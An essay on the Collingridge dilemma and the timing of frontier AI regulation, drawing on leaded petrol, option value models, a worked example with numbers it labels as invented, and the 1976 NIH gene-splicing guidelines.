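# The Collingridge dilemma and when to regulate frontier AI

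## The dilemma and Collingridge's own answer to it

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and students of technology policy have since named it after him. Legislatures now face the dilemma with artificial intelligence. Some of their advisers warn that rules written early will lock in mistakes, while others warn that the industry will be too rich and too useful to govern by the time anyone knows enough to write good rules.

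Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, lays out the two conditions from which Collingridge's argument starts. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. But "by the time these consequences are apparent", Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted their effects on the air or the oil supply. Today those effects are well known, but very little can be done about them quickly.

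The dilemma combines two problems that need different remedies. The knowledge problem is that early on, too little is known to say what control is needed. The power problem is that later, when the need for control is known, vested interests and dependence on the technology make it hard to impose. Better research helps with the knowledge problem, but it doesn't help a government that knows what to do and lacks the votes to do it. Collingridge wrote that control was difficult, "and not rarely impossible", which leaves a good deal of room for cases where it works.

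### What a law on frontier AI can take hold of

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, in which computers adjust many numerical settings until the program's outputs fit the data and goals its developers chose. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually refer to the amount of computation used in training instead. A compute threshold is a number of training operations (in effect, single additions and multiplications), such as 10^26, above which a legal duty applies.

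Compute thresholds are attractive largely because of the knowledge problem. A developer can estimate the computation before a training run begins, but nobody can say for certain what the finished model will be able to do. However, engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of capability over time.

Once a legislature has decided which models to cover, it can choose from four main kinds of rule, which differ in how much it must know beforehand. A transparency law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, without setting the level of safety they must reach. It requires the least foresight, and is partly meant to produce knowledge. An audit rule requires an outside examiner to check the developer against some standard, which may be only the developer's own plan. Liability makes a developer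 pay for harm it has caused. A court judges the case afterwards, when the facts are available, but compensation will fall short if the damage exceeds what any company could pay. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, so the licensing body has to know in advance what counts as safe enough. Legislatures can combine these rules.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

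Most people who cite Collingridge stop at the dilemma. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) reviewed the use of Collingridge in writing on "responsible innovation", a science policy movement that wants researchers and funders to consider social effects from the start. They found that writers often cited him but engaged little with his work. The writers paid most attention to the knowledge problem, and tended to answer it with earlier consultation and more reflective researchers.

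Collingridge's own answer was to choose options that would do little harm if they proved wrong. He thought the search for better forecasts was a mistake. Standard decision theory deals with risk, where the decider lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and picks the option with the best expected result. Collingridge held that nobody can do this for a young technology, because nobody can list the outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. He called this deciding under ignorance. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute theories but never prove them, he denied that any decision could be shown to be right beforehand. *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making*, a thesis from Collingridge's own university, likewise concludes that decisions that are easy to reverse should be favoured, because any decision may prove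 mistaken.

Collingridge derived several tests from this, and an invented example may help distinguish them. Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can build one large station, which takes all ten years, or add small stations one after another, each of which takes two years and costs more per megawatt. Demand stops growing in the fourth year.

Collingridge puts corrigibility first. A decision is corrigible when people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, before it has done much damage, and can then correct it quickly and cheaply. (AI safety researchers use the same word for an AI system that accepts correction from its operators. Here it always has Collingridge's meaning.) If the extra electricity turns out not to be needed, a company building small stations can keep the ones it has and not order the next. A company building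 one large station has spent four years' money on something that produces no electricity, and must choose between finishing a station nobody needs and writing off the work. Collingridge called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody can know the control cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, since there is less to lose if they turn out badly.

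Flexibility depends on the options that remain. The company with small stations can choose a different type for the next one or spend the money on insulating houses, while the company with the large station has already committed its budget, engineers and site.

Controllability is close to corrigibility, and in one passage Collingridge treated correcting errors easily, steering a system easily and keeping options open as equivalent. Genus and Stirling nevertheless find a useful distinction between the two in his work. Corrigibility is about repairing a particular error, while controllability is about whether people outside the organisation can change the direction of the whole programme, and how quickly and at what cost. An electricity company might be excellent at cancelling surplus power stations and still ignore a public that wants it to burn less coal.

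A choice can also be insensitive to error, meaning that someone who got the forecast wrong ends up not much worse off than someone who got it right. The company with small stations can misjudge demand for a decade and still spend close to what it would have spent with perfect foresight.

Collingridge himself said that flexibility usually costs a lot. The small stations in the example cost more per megawatt, and if demand grows as expected, the company will have paid extra for flexibility it never used.

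### Where entrenchment comes from

Entrenchment is the growth of investment, dependence and political support around a technology, which makes it hard to change. This happens partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge also identified several other obstacles to change, and Genus and Stirling complain that later writers have mostly ignored them.

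Lead time and scale go together. Collingridge found the same warning signs in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle: years between decision and use, very large single units, heavy capital spending and a need for special infrastructure. The size of such projects can make them cheap to run once they work, but it also makes the mistake enormous if they turn out to be the wrong choice. These signs are visible at the start, before the effects of the technology are.

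Competition also narrows the choice. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge argued that firms or countries can become so sure of what the future holds that they compete only to get there first. They then improve one design and leave the others unexplored.

Collingridge also worried about experts. He thought the specialists governments rely on tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and that they serve the large organisations that pay for their work. Where outsiders cannot examine that work, dogmatism sets in, and an industry can avoid criticism of its favourite commitments for a long time.

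Finally, he described what he called the hedging circle. Planners in an energy ministry, afraid of blackouts, assume generous growth in demand and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers adjust to plentiful electricity and use more, so the forecast comes true and justifies the next round of building. The planners compare the consequences of too much supply with those of too little, and too little always looks worse. They never fairly compare building more with saving energy or building on a smaller scale. The circle is hard to break because the planners are all acting sensibly by their own standards.

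### Leaded petrol

Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's cases, and it fits his account less neatly than one might expect.

Early petrol engines were prone to knock, in which fuel ignited at the wrong moment and could damage the engine. Higher compression made engines more efficient but worsened the knock. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Vaclav Smil, lists three ways to deal with knock that were available in the first two decades of the twentieth century. Makers could keep compression low, as Ford did in the Model T of 1908, build smaller and more efficient engines for better fuel, or put an additive in the petrol. Researchers at General Motors first tried lead in 1921. They knew of other additives, and Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that they expected to make more money with lead.

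Sales of leaded petrol began in 1923, and public hearings on it followed in 1925. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference that year that lead was as serious a danger to public health as infectious disease. He expected the poisoning to set in unnoticed and conditions to worsen gradually. Health experts pressed for a permanent ban. The General Motors researchers told the hearings that no alternatives existed, although, as Kovarik recounts in *ETHYL*, they had believed a few years earlier that ethyl alcohol would be the fuel of the future once oil ran out. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the industry, argued that sales should continue until someone showed that the public was being harmed, and his view delayed serious controls for about four decades.

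So in 1925 the knowledge problem was real but far from total. An eminent physiologist had identified the danger and predicted that it would develop gradually. The government lacked proof, but it could choose who should have to supply it.

Collingridge's tests would have counted against lead even without the proof. The body stores lead in the skeleton, so stopping the exposure does not promptly undo it. The harm builds gradually and without warning, which makes finding the mistake slow and expensive. Lead also became harder to abandon over time. *A Historical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Gasoline Octane Number*, by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and the University of Tennessee, traces how the compression of American engines and the octane rating of American petrol (its resistance to knock) developed together from 1925 onward. Carmakers designed engines for the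 fuel on sale, refiners made fuel for the engines on the road, and each model year made going back harder. By 1968 American petrol used about 262,000 tons of lead a year, nearly a fifth of all the lead the country used, according to McEvoy (1979) in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised.

McEvoy also shows how much depended on one man's research. Kehoe had studied workers in the lead industry and concluded that lead did harm only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood, the level above which adults had symptoms a doctor could see. City dwellers in Britain had between 10 and 25. Kehoe found up to 15 in Mexican villagers who lived far from any industry, took this for a natural level and inferred that city levels were safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson thought the natural level might be as low as 0.2. If Patterson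 was right, people in British cities carried 50 to 125 times the natural amount, and the levels Kehoe found in the villagers were not natural either. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge called the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem".

Surprisingly little was settled when McEvoy wrote, fifty-four years after the hearings. He thought most of the evidence of harm at ordinary exposures was barely circumstantial, and he recorded the manufacturers' point that nobody had traced a childhood illness to car exhaust. The same year, Herbert Needleman began to publish his study of lead in children's milk teeth. Sutton's history of leaded petrol for *Chemistry World* reports that children in streets with heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as children in leafy suburbs, and that the more exposed children scored four points lower on average in IQ tests. The Lead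 Industries Association asked Congress to abandon or delay its plans for legislation.

In Collingridge's summary, a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control later. Leaded fuel posed both problems at once. It was already entrenched while its harms were still uncertain, and the interests that had formed around it helped keep them uncertain. This is a worse predicament than the one in his summary, and it means that a government waiting for evidence should ask who will gather it.

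McEvoy's approach is a good example of deciding under ignorance. He could not compare costs with benefits, because nobody knew the benefits, but he could estimate what each way of cutting exhaust lead would cost per microgram removed from the average person's blood. If one of them was cheap, a government could adopt it as a sort of insurance, and it would be worth spending more as the danger became more definite. He also saw that waiting for solid proof was risky too, since damage to a child's development might be permanent.

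Removing lead from petrol took decades. In 1973 the American Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead content. The industry sued, and an appeals court upheld the order in 1976. Catalytic converters also helped the regulators, because lead ruins them and carmakers fitted them from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. Kovarik dates the sale of the Ethyl brand from 1923 to 1986. A federal ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, seventy-one years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell it at ordinary pumps, stopped in 2021.

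### Objections to the answer

Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, so somebody must decide how much to spend, and that depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be. Collingridge had said that nobody can predict this for a new technology. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have judged how much to spend on monitoring it either. Croy adds that "keep your options open" is poor advice as it stands, since every decision closes some options and opens others. People want more good options, and to tell the good ones from the bad they need some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out.

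Collingridge's partial reply was that flexibility can be judged from the system itself, without information about how the system will fare in the world. An engineer can indeed read lead time, unit size and capital cost off a plan. His argument seems right as far as it goes, and it is enough to rank two otherwise similar options. But it doesn't establish how much to give up for the more flexible one, and on that point Croy has the stronger argument. A country racing to cure a disease may reasonably choose the faster, more rigid course.

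Croy's own proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. He says that complete ignorance and complete knowledge are both rare, and that with most technologies people can predict some things to some degree. When they know very little, they should pursue several paths and make sure that some are easy to correct. As they learn more, they can narrow the field. Calculating how much to give up to keep a choice open requires at least rough probabilities.

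Genus and Stirling think well of Collingridge and want people to use his work more, especially his insistence that governing technology is a struggle with entrenched interests, and that those interests should be publicly accountable for their part in it. But they find his account of the politics incomplete. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, yet never explained how to identify them beforehand or how to give them real influence against much stronger parties. They also think he paid too little attention to institutions, and that his preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems that seem to demand large and rapid change, such as global warming. They answer that small steps can add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains.

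One of the passages they quote raises a further difficulty. In his later work, Collingridge wanted learning by trial and error to involve many interest groups sharing power, each with a veto. Vetoes protect well against rash commitments, but they also make existing commitments hard to correct, because the group that profits from a mistake can block the correction. Legislatures face this problem when they try to repeal a subsidy.

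### Where frontier AI falls

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) reviews about forty years of mainly environmental and safety regulation and asks where governments coped well and where they did not. He distinguishes the knowledge needed for control from the capacity to exercise it, meaning legal authority, technical competence, administration and political support.

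He finds that governments have done best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what its exhaust contains. Regulation usually arrives late in such cases. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone reduced their emissions. But regulation then catches up, provided that the environment does not collapse suddenly in the meantime. Some of the harm that frontier models cause is of this kind. Courts already know how to deal with fraud, including when a model writes the fraudulent letter.

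Parson's next group of successes surprisingly includes nuclear power, the technology in which Collingridge saw his dilemma at its strongest. Nobody could calculate the chance of a serious reactor accident with much confidence. But there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and everyone dreaded a meltdown enough to accept strict control, with several layers of protection. Parson counts no projected public deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island, and thinks that even Chernobyl, with about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer, compares well with the yearly toll of coal in the United States. This counts against Collingridge on safety, but doesn't address his other complaint about nuclear power, that stations so large and slow to build make planning errors very expensive.

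Parson's remaining group of successes is scientific research with a remote chance of catastrophe, though he says he is unsure whether it belongs there. When biologists first spliced genes in the 1970s, some experts feared that an engineered organism would spread out of control. Biologists paused the work, assessed the danger and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Public funding gave governments influence over the research, and the scientists were few and knew one another. Nothing terrible happened, which may be due to good management or to luck.

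One hard case is a harm that works in a way nobody had identified before. The effect of low doses of lead on children is a close example, though not one Parson gives. Scientists disagree in good faith about such harms for a while, and the affected industry adds disagreement of its own. Governments have also struggled when the danger depends mostly on how people choose to use a technology. Parson gives the smartphone as an example and points to the long history of attempts to limit harm from firearms. Technologies that nobody can define are perhaps the hardest to regulate. People give a single name to a loose collection of methods and uses, argue about the name, and then write rules that catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, or that can be evaded with a small technical change. Parson put artificial intelligence in this group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

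Parson was writing about AI in general, before anyone legislated for frontier models, but his classification also fits them on the knowledge side of the dilemma. A frontier model is a general capability that people can use for teaching, programming or breaking into computers, and its effects depend on uses its developers may not have thought of. Some of its dangers may also work in ways nobody has yet identified, which would put it in two of Parson's difficult groups at once.

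Frontier AI is easy to control in some ways and hard in others. The largest models are trained in a small number of very expensive data centres, which a handful of companies own or rent. In this respect frontier AI is closer to nuclear power than to firearms. This concentration explains why legislators like compute thresholds, which let them specify what they are regulating when they would otherwise struggle to define it. But unlike nuclear power, AI does not inspire a shared dread that would make strict control uncontroversial. Its funding is also mostly private, so governments cannot attach conditions to it as they did with research on genes. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for others to download, there are very many points to control instead of a few. Frontier AI therefore belongs among Parson's weakly defined technologies. It offers one unusually good opportunity for control,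 at the training stage, but only while frontier training stays expensive and concentrated.

In such cases, Parson advises regulators to act with less certainty than they normally want, and sometimes to impose more control than will later prove justified. His condition is that rules adopted in ignorance can be tightened, loosened or changed in scope as experience accumulates. He would also give more authority to technically competent bodies to make those changes. Collingridge, with Kehoe in mind, would have been uneasy about that. This worry applies especially to frontier AI, because much of the relevant expertise is in the companies that the rules would govern.

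### The law as a thing that entrenches

Parson's condition is hard to meet because a law can become entrenched just as a technology can. Suppose a statute defines a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it. Companies hire staff to comply with the statute and plan their training runs around it. An agency builds its forms and routines on the definition, courts interpret it, and other legislatures copy it. Firms just below the threshold acquire an interest in keeping it where it is. Ten years later, the threshold may no longer identify dangerous models, but it may still be in force because nobody has assembled the majority needed to change it. This is legal lock-in, in which a rule or definition outlasts the reasons for it because it is hard to change.

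Collingridge's tests therefore apply to the statute as well as to the model. They cover how soon anyone would find out that the rule was mistaken, who would be looking, and what damage it would do before then. A threshold that an agency can revise in a few months has a low control cost, while one that needs a new act of the legislature has a high one. A duty to publish a safety plan leaves most later options open, whereas a law that forbids other legislatures to act closes many of them at once. The same tests apply to a decision to pass no law. If that decision proves wrong, the correction will have to overcome whatever has grown up around the technology in the meantime, as it did with petrol.

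## Acting early or waiting, worked as a decision problem

Croy complained that Collingridge told people to give something up for flexibility without telling them how much. Economists had found a way to calculate that amount six years before Collingridge's book appeared, though they were thinking about land and forests. They called it option value, and for waiting, it is what someone gains by learning more before making a decision that is hard to undo.

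### A forest that nobody can put back

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that can be left wild or developed. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version of the argument, which has two periods. An owner who develops the land in the first period cannot undo that in the second, while an owner who preserves it can still do either. At the start, nobody knows how much people will value wild land later, but everyone finds out when the second period begins.

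A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain future values with their averages and picks a plan at once. Fisher says that generations of analysts did this, himself included. The trouble is that an owner who has waited need not follow the plan that looked best on average. She can see how things turned out and then choose. If K is the value in period two of keeping the land wild, D is the value of developing it, and E means the expected (that is, probability-weighted) value, then

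option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]).

The value of information is the average result of choosing after finding out, minus the average result of making the choice that looks best on average beforehand. It can't be negative, because someone who learns something can always ignore it and make the same choice anyway.

The OECD guidance chapter *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example of a forest that may hold something precious, such as useful genetic material. If it does, keeping the forest throughout is worth 320, while keeping it at first and then clearing it is worth 140. If it doesn't, keeping it throughout is worth only 60, and clearing it late is still worth 140. An owner who waits to find out will keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. On average, she does better than an owner who clears it now or one who commits to never clearing it.

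Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion about a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Option value therefore exists even without risk aversion, provided that the planner will learn something and still be free to act on it.

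In the forest case, the owner takes the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, looked instead at harm that becomes irreversible because an authority does nothing. One of their examples was a lake taking in too many nutrients from sewage. If the authority lets this continue, another species may replace the trout, which may not return even when the water is nearly as clean as before. If it controls the pollution and then learns that the lake was never in danger, it can allow the pollution to resume. Here option value favours early action. Their general rule is to compare how much use the authority could make of new information if it had acted and if it had not.

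People who want to delay a law on frontier AI and people who want to pass one can both appeal to option value. They disagree about whether a premature law or a society's dependence on the technology would be harder to undo. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that an authority can lift a control it turns out not to need, but opponents of early AI laws dispute this.

### Sunk costs on both sides

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, put both kinds of irreversibility into one model in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, a 1998 working paper that a journal published in 2000. In the model, a government decides when to cut emissions of a pollutant that accumulates. The policy has sunk costs, which nobody can recover if it proves unnecessary. For example, a power company can't get back the money it spent on equipment to clean its smoke. This is a reason to wait. But a later policy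 can't quickly remove pollution that has already built up, which is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both considerations, so it can err in either direction.

In Pindyck's numerical example, a country can permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, but that figure changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20% a year. The pollutant clears at 2% a year. The government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, because the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the $0.5 billion net benefit of acting now. Without uncertainty, the threshold would be $16, so the government should already have acted. With twice the volatility, the threshold would be nearly $60.

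Permanent damage, by contrast, is a reason to act earlier. Pindyck also worked out a version in which the amount of pollutant fluctuates at random. In that version, the government should act when the stock reaches about 13 million tons if the pollutant clears at 2% a year, but at less than 7 million tons if it never clears.

In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty means more delay. Adopting the policy commits the country to all of the policy's future costs, while a short delay adds only a short period's emissions. Pindyck conceded that it may be extreme to treat every cost of a policy as sunk. For frontier AI, a more important assumption is that the government can adopt the policy whenever it likes. The models leave out lobbying that intensifies as the polluting industry grows, and elections that remove the majority for acting. Pindyck does mention how hard it is to get agreement on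 a major policy, but only as a reason why governments can't revise their rules often. The same difficulty could stop a government from adopting the policy at all. The power problem is a reason to fear that this will happen, in which case the option to adopt the policy later would be worth nothing.

### Adopting a technology slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, also economists at MIT, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to withdraw language models once pupils rely on them, even if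 the models prove to harm learning. A more capable technology does more damage after a disaster because it is also more useful to people who misuse it.

In this model, society learns about the risk by seeing whether a disaster happens. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser harms too. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without one therefore lowers the estimate, which falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

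Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the main calculation, a sector that has switched has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. A technology that improves faster should therefore spread more slowly, which Acemoglu and Lensman admit looks paradoxical. They explain that the possible damage also grows faster, while a few years' delay loses little compared with such large future gains. The effect reverses if the damage would be small relative to output.

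In the model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy, and so be among the first to switch. A uniform tax would slow adoption but wouldn't change the order. Separate taxes for each sector could correct it, but the government would need to know the damage in each one in detail. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a cruder rule, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free. They prove that some version of this rule does better than no regulation.

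The periods of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain their inputs are. The case for going gradually is stronger, but it depends on society noticing a disaster when it happens. Anyone who had applied the model to leaded petrol in 1960 would have taken the lack of proof of harm as good news, although few independent scientists had been looking for any. The model also allows for technology becoming entrenched but assumes that regulation is easy to relax. It deals with the use of AI in particular sectors, so it is more relevant to rules for schools or hospitals than to a compute threshold for developers.

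### An illustration with invented numbers

Pindyck modeled a policy that is hard to reverse, and Acemoglu and Lensman modeled a technology that is. The Collingridge dilemma also requires the possibility that a legislature will lose its chance to act if it waits. The following example includes that possibility and uses invented numbers.

A legislature must decide in period one whether to regulate frontier AI. The technology has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, all of it in period two, when everyone knows whether the danger is real.

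If the legislature acts early, it passes a rule that costs 2 in period one. With probability r, it can repair the rule once it learns whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, the repaired rule costs 8 more and leaves 10 of the harm. If there is no danger, the legislature repeals the rule at no further cost. With probability 1 − r, the legislature cannot change the rule. The rule then costs 8 more whether or not the danger is real, and if the danger is real, it leaves 50 of the harm.

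Waiting adds no loss of its own. If the danger proves real, the legislature passes a good rule with probability k, which adds a loss of 8 and leaves 10 of the harm. Without a good rule, the full harm of 100 occurs.

The variable r measures how easily an early law can be corrected, so a low r means legal lock-in. The variable k is the chance that regulators can still control frontier AI once its effects are known, even though it has become entrenched.

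A repairable rule costs 18 in the one case in five where the danger is real, or 3.6 on average. A stuck rule costs 8 for certain and 50 in one case in five, or 18 on average. With the initial 2 added,

expected cost of acting = 2 + 3.6r + 18(1 − r) = 20 − 14.4r.

A legislature that waits pays only if the danger is real, so

expected cost of waiting = 0.2 × [18k + 100(1 − k)] = 20 − 16.4k.

Acting early has a lower expected loss than waiting when r exceeds about 1.14k. If the legislature is certain that it could repair an early rule and that it could pass a good one later (r = k = 1), the expected loss is 3.6 from waiting and 5.6 from acting, so waiting is better, as in the forest example. But if the chance of passing a good rule later is only 50% (k = 0.5), acting is better once the chance of repair exceeds about 57%.

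An opponent of an early law must therefore show both that statutes are hard to amend and that a good law would be likely enough to pass later. An advocate who points to the industry's growing power must likewise show that a bad early law could still be repaired, since the same power might prevent it. These are questions of fact. The rules that legislatures wrote early for other technologies give some evidence about r, and governments' responses to the visible risks of 2026 give some about k.

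The answer also depends heavily on how likely the harm is.

| Chance of harm | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Acting is cheaper when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 − 9.6r | 5 − 4.1k | r exceeds about 0.78 + 0.43k |
| 20% | 20 − 14.4r | 20 − 16.4k | r exceeds about 1.14k |
| 50% | 35 − 24r | 50 − 41k | r exceeds about 1.71k − 0.63 |

At 5%, a legislature with no hope of passing a good law later would still need to be 78% sure it could repair an early one to justify acting early. If k is above about 0.51, waiting is better even if the legislature is certain it could repair an early law. The main risk at this level is keeping a burdensome law indefinitely to protect against something harmless. At 50%, a law that can never be repaired is still better than waiting if k is below about 0.37, because it is certain to remove half the harm and a legislature that waits will probably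 remove none.

The assumption that a stuck rule removes half the harm is generous, because a rule aimed at the wrong models might remove hardly any. If the stuck rule left a harm of 90 instead of 50, then at a 20% chance of harm the early law would be the better choice only if r exceeded about 0.36 + 0.73k.

### A disclosure law as a third choice

The legislature could also pass a disclosure law, a low-cost kind of transparency law. Suppose it costs 0.5, prevents no harm, and affects only k.

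Each percentage point added to k lowers the expected loss from waiting by 0.164, so the disclosure law beats plain waiting if it raises k by just over 3 points. It might do so by giving officials a reason to hire people who understand the technology, or by giving voters evidence. Suppose r is 0.5 and k is 0.4. The expected loss is then 12.8 with the early rule, 13.4 with plain waiting, and 12.3 with a disclosure law that raises k to 0.5.

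If the disclosure law lowers k, it is worse than doing nothing. This could happen if politicians feel that they have dealt with AI and move on, or if companies argue that any further rule would duplicate it. Safety advocates disagree about weak laws because of this possibility. A limited law that people value partly because it may make a stronger law possible is called a foothold, and a disclosure law that prevents nothing has no other value. The rise in k that it needs also depends on the chance of harm. It must add about 12 points if that chance is 5%, and little more than one if it is 50%.

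### Assumptions that could change the answer

In the illustration, everyone learns the truth in period two whatever the legislature does. Fisher and Hanemann assumed something similar, as did Acemoglu and Lensman. But a rule can affect what people learn. If developers have information that nobody else can get, a legislature that waits may know no more in period two than it did in period one. A disclosure law would then be worth something even if it had no direct effect on k. A strict rule could reduce learning, because people discover some faults only by using a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be worth adopting a technology early in a few sectors as an experiment.

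Some of the harm may also arrive before period two. The OECD chapter makes this point about global warming, where the damage mounts while governments wait for better science. This favours acting early if the rule would prevent some of that early harm. But an early accident that frightened voters could raise k, making a legislature that had waited more likely to pass a good law.

The example gives the legislature a single probability of harm, but real legislators disagree about it. If r is 0.6 and k is 0.5, a legislator who puts the chance of harm at 5% should want to wait and one who puts it at 50% should want to act, even if they agree about everything else. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) faced the same difficulty in *Both Eyes Open*, which uses a more elaborate model in which AI companies race to market and can go faster by neglecting safety. In their model, regulation slows companies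 needlessly if the risk is low and the advantage from cutting corners is large. They cite the Collingridge dilemma as the reason both quantities are so uncertain. Collingridge would have gone further and denied that anyone could honestly supply the example's 20%. According to the OECD chapter, waiting may help even then, because it may reveal the probabilities.

Finally, averages are a poor guide when the possible harm is as large as some people fear. If every harm in the example is a hundred times larger and its chance stays at 20%, the cost of the rules hardly matters, and even an unrepairable law beats waiting unless k is above about 0.55. Human extinction is even harder to fit into the calculation, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman count losses in simple proportion to their size, and acknowledge work by the economist Charles Jones showing that the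 answer can change greatly with people's aversion to risk. Anyone who treats extinction as a large enough loss can make a very small probability of it outweigh everything else. The result then depends almost entirely on that probability and the size assigned to the loss, and nobody knows how to check either number.

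## Rules written early and what became of them, 1976 to 2026

Opponents of early AI laws argue that a legislature that gets one wrong will be stuck with it. In the illustration's terms, they think r, the chance of repairing an early rule, is low. Governments have written early rules for several technologies since the 1970s, and the history of those rules gives some idea of whether the opponents are right.

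### How a rule gets stuck

A rule can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, partly because companies that have paid to comply lose some of that money if its definitions change. They may come to like the rule because new competitors will have to pay too.

Legislatures also copy one another's definitions. In November 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system to ensure its "continued relevance", as Neuillé (2025) reports in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*. The European Union and Colorado both used definitions close to the revised one in their 2024 laws. Copying saves work and helps companies that operate in several places. But once a definition has spread, a legislature that improves it no longer matches the rest, so each has a reason to leave it alone even if they all think it is poor.

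Legislative time is also scarce. A bill in the US Congress dies if it hasn't passed by the end of a two-year term, and its supporters have to start again. An outdated definition rarely causes a crisis, so a bill to correct it tends to wait behind more urgent ones. The people who gain from the outdated definition have good reason to defend it, and they are often better organised than the many people who each lose a little.

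All these pressures take time to build, and most of them, such as an agency's reliance on its powers, can develop only after a rule is in force.

### Guidelines for gene splicing

The American biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s wanted rules before they resumed. Donald Fredrickson, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), was responsible for writing them. NIH paid for most of the research, and according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought an agency should not regulate work it funded. Other scientists, including James Watson, wanted NIH to set a common standard. Fredrickson issued guidelines in June 1976.

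Nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, so the guidelines were strict at first. As Talbot (1983) recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they set a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks and protective clothing. Biological containment meant using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists who devised this approach wanted NIH to review the rules at least once a year and relax them only if evidence changed the estimate of the risk.

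Fredrickson insisted on guidelines because NIH could revise them more easily than regulations. A scientist who ignored them could still lose NIH funding. The Food and Drug Administration and other agencies made the few private laboratories in the field follow the guidelines too. Between 1976 and 1979, some members of Congress who wanted a statute introduced at least twelve bills. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and most modest, which would have replaced local rules with temporary federal ones. Congress was too divided to pass any of them.

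A revised version took effect in January 1979, after experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* had caused no harm. It eased containment for those experiments and set a procedure for further changes, in which an advisory committee would discuss each proposal in public and the NIH director would then decide. A year later NIH again lowered physical containment for many experiments with one laboratory strain, which about 80% of all studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

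These guidelines were highly corrigible by Collingridge's standard. They allowed most of the research to continue, so evidence about the danger came in quickly, and one official could act on it. The procedure also partly addressed Collingridge's worry about experts. In December 1978 the committee gained fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson had doubts about letting in laymen but changed his mind when he saw that they eased the political tension.

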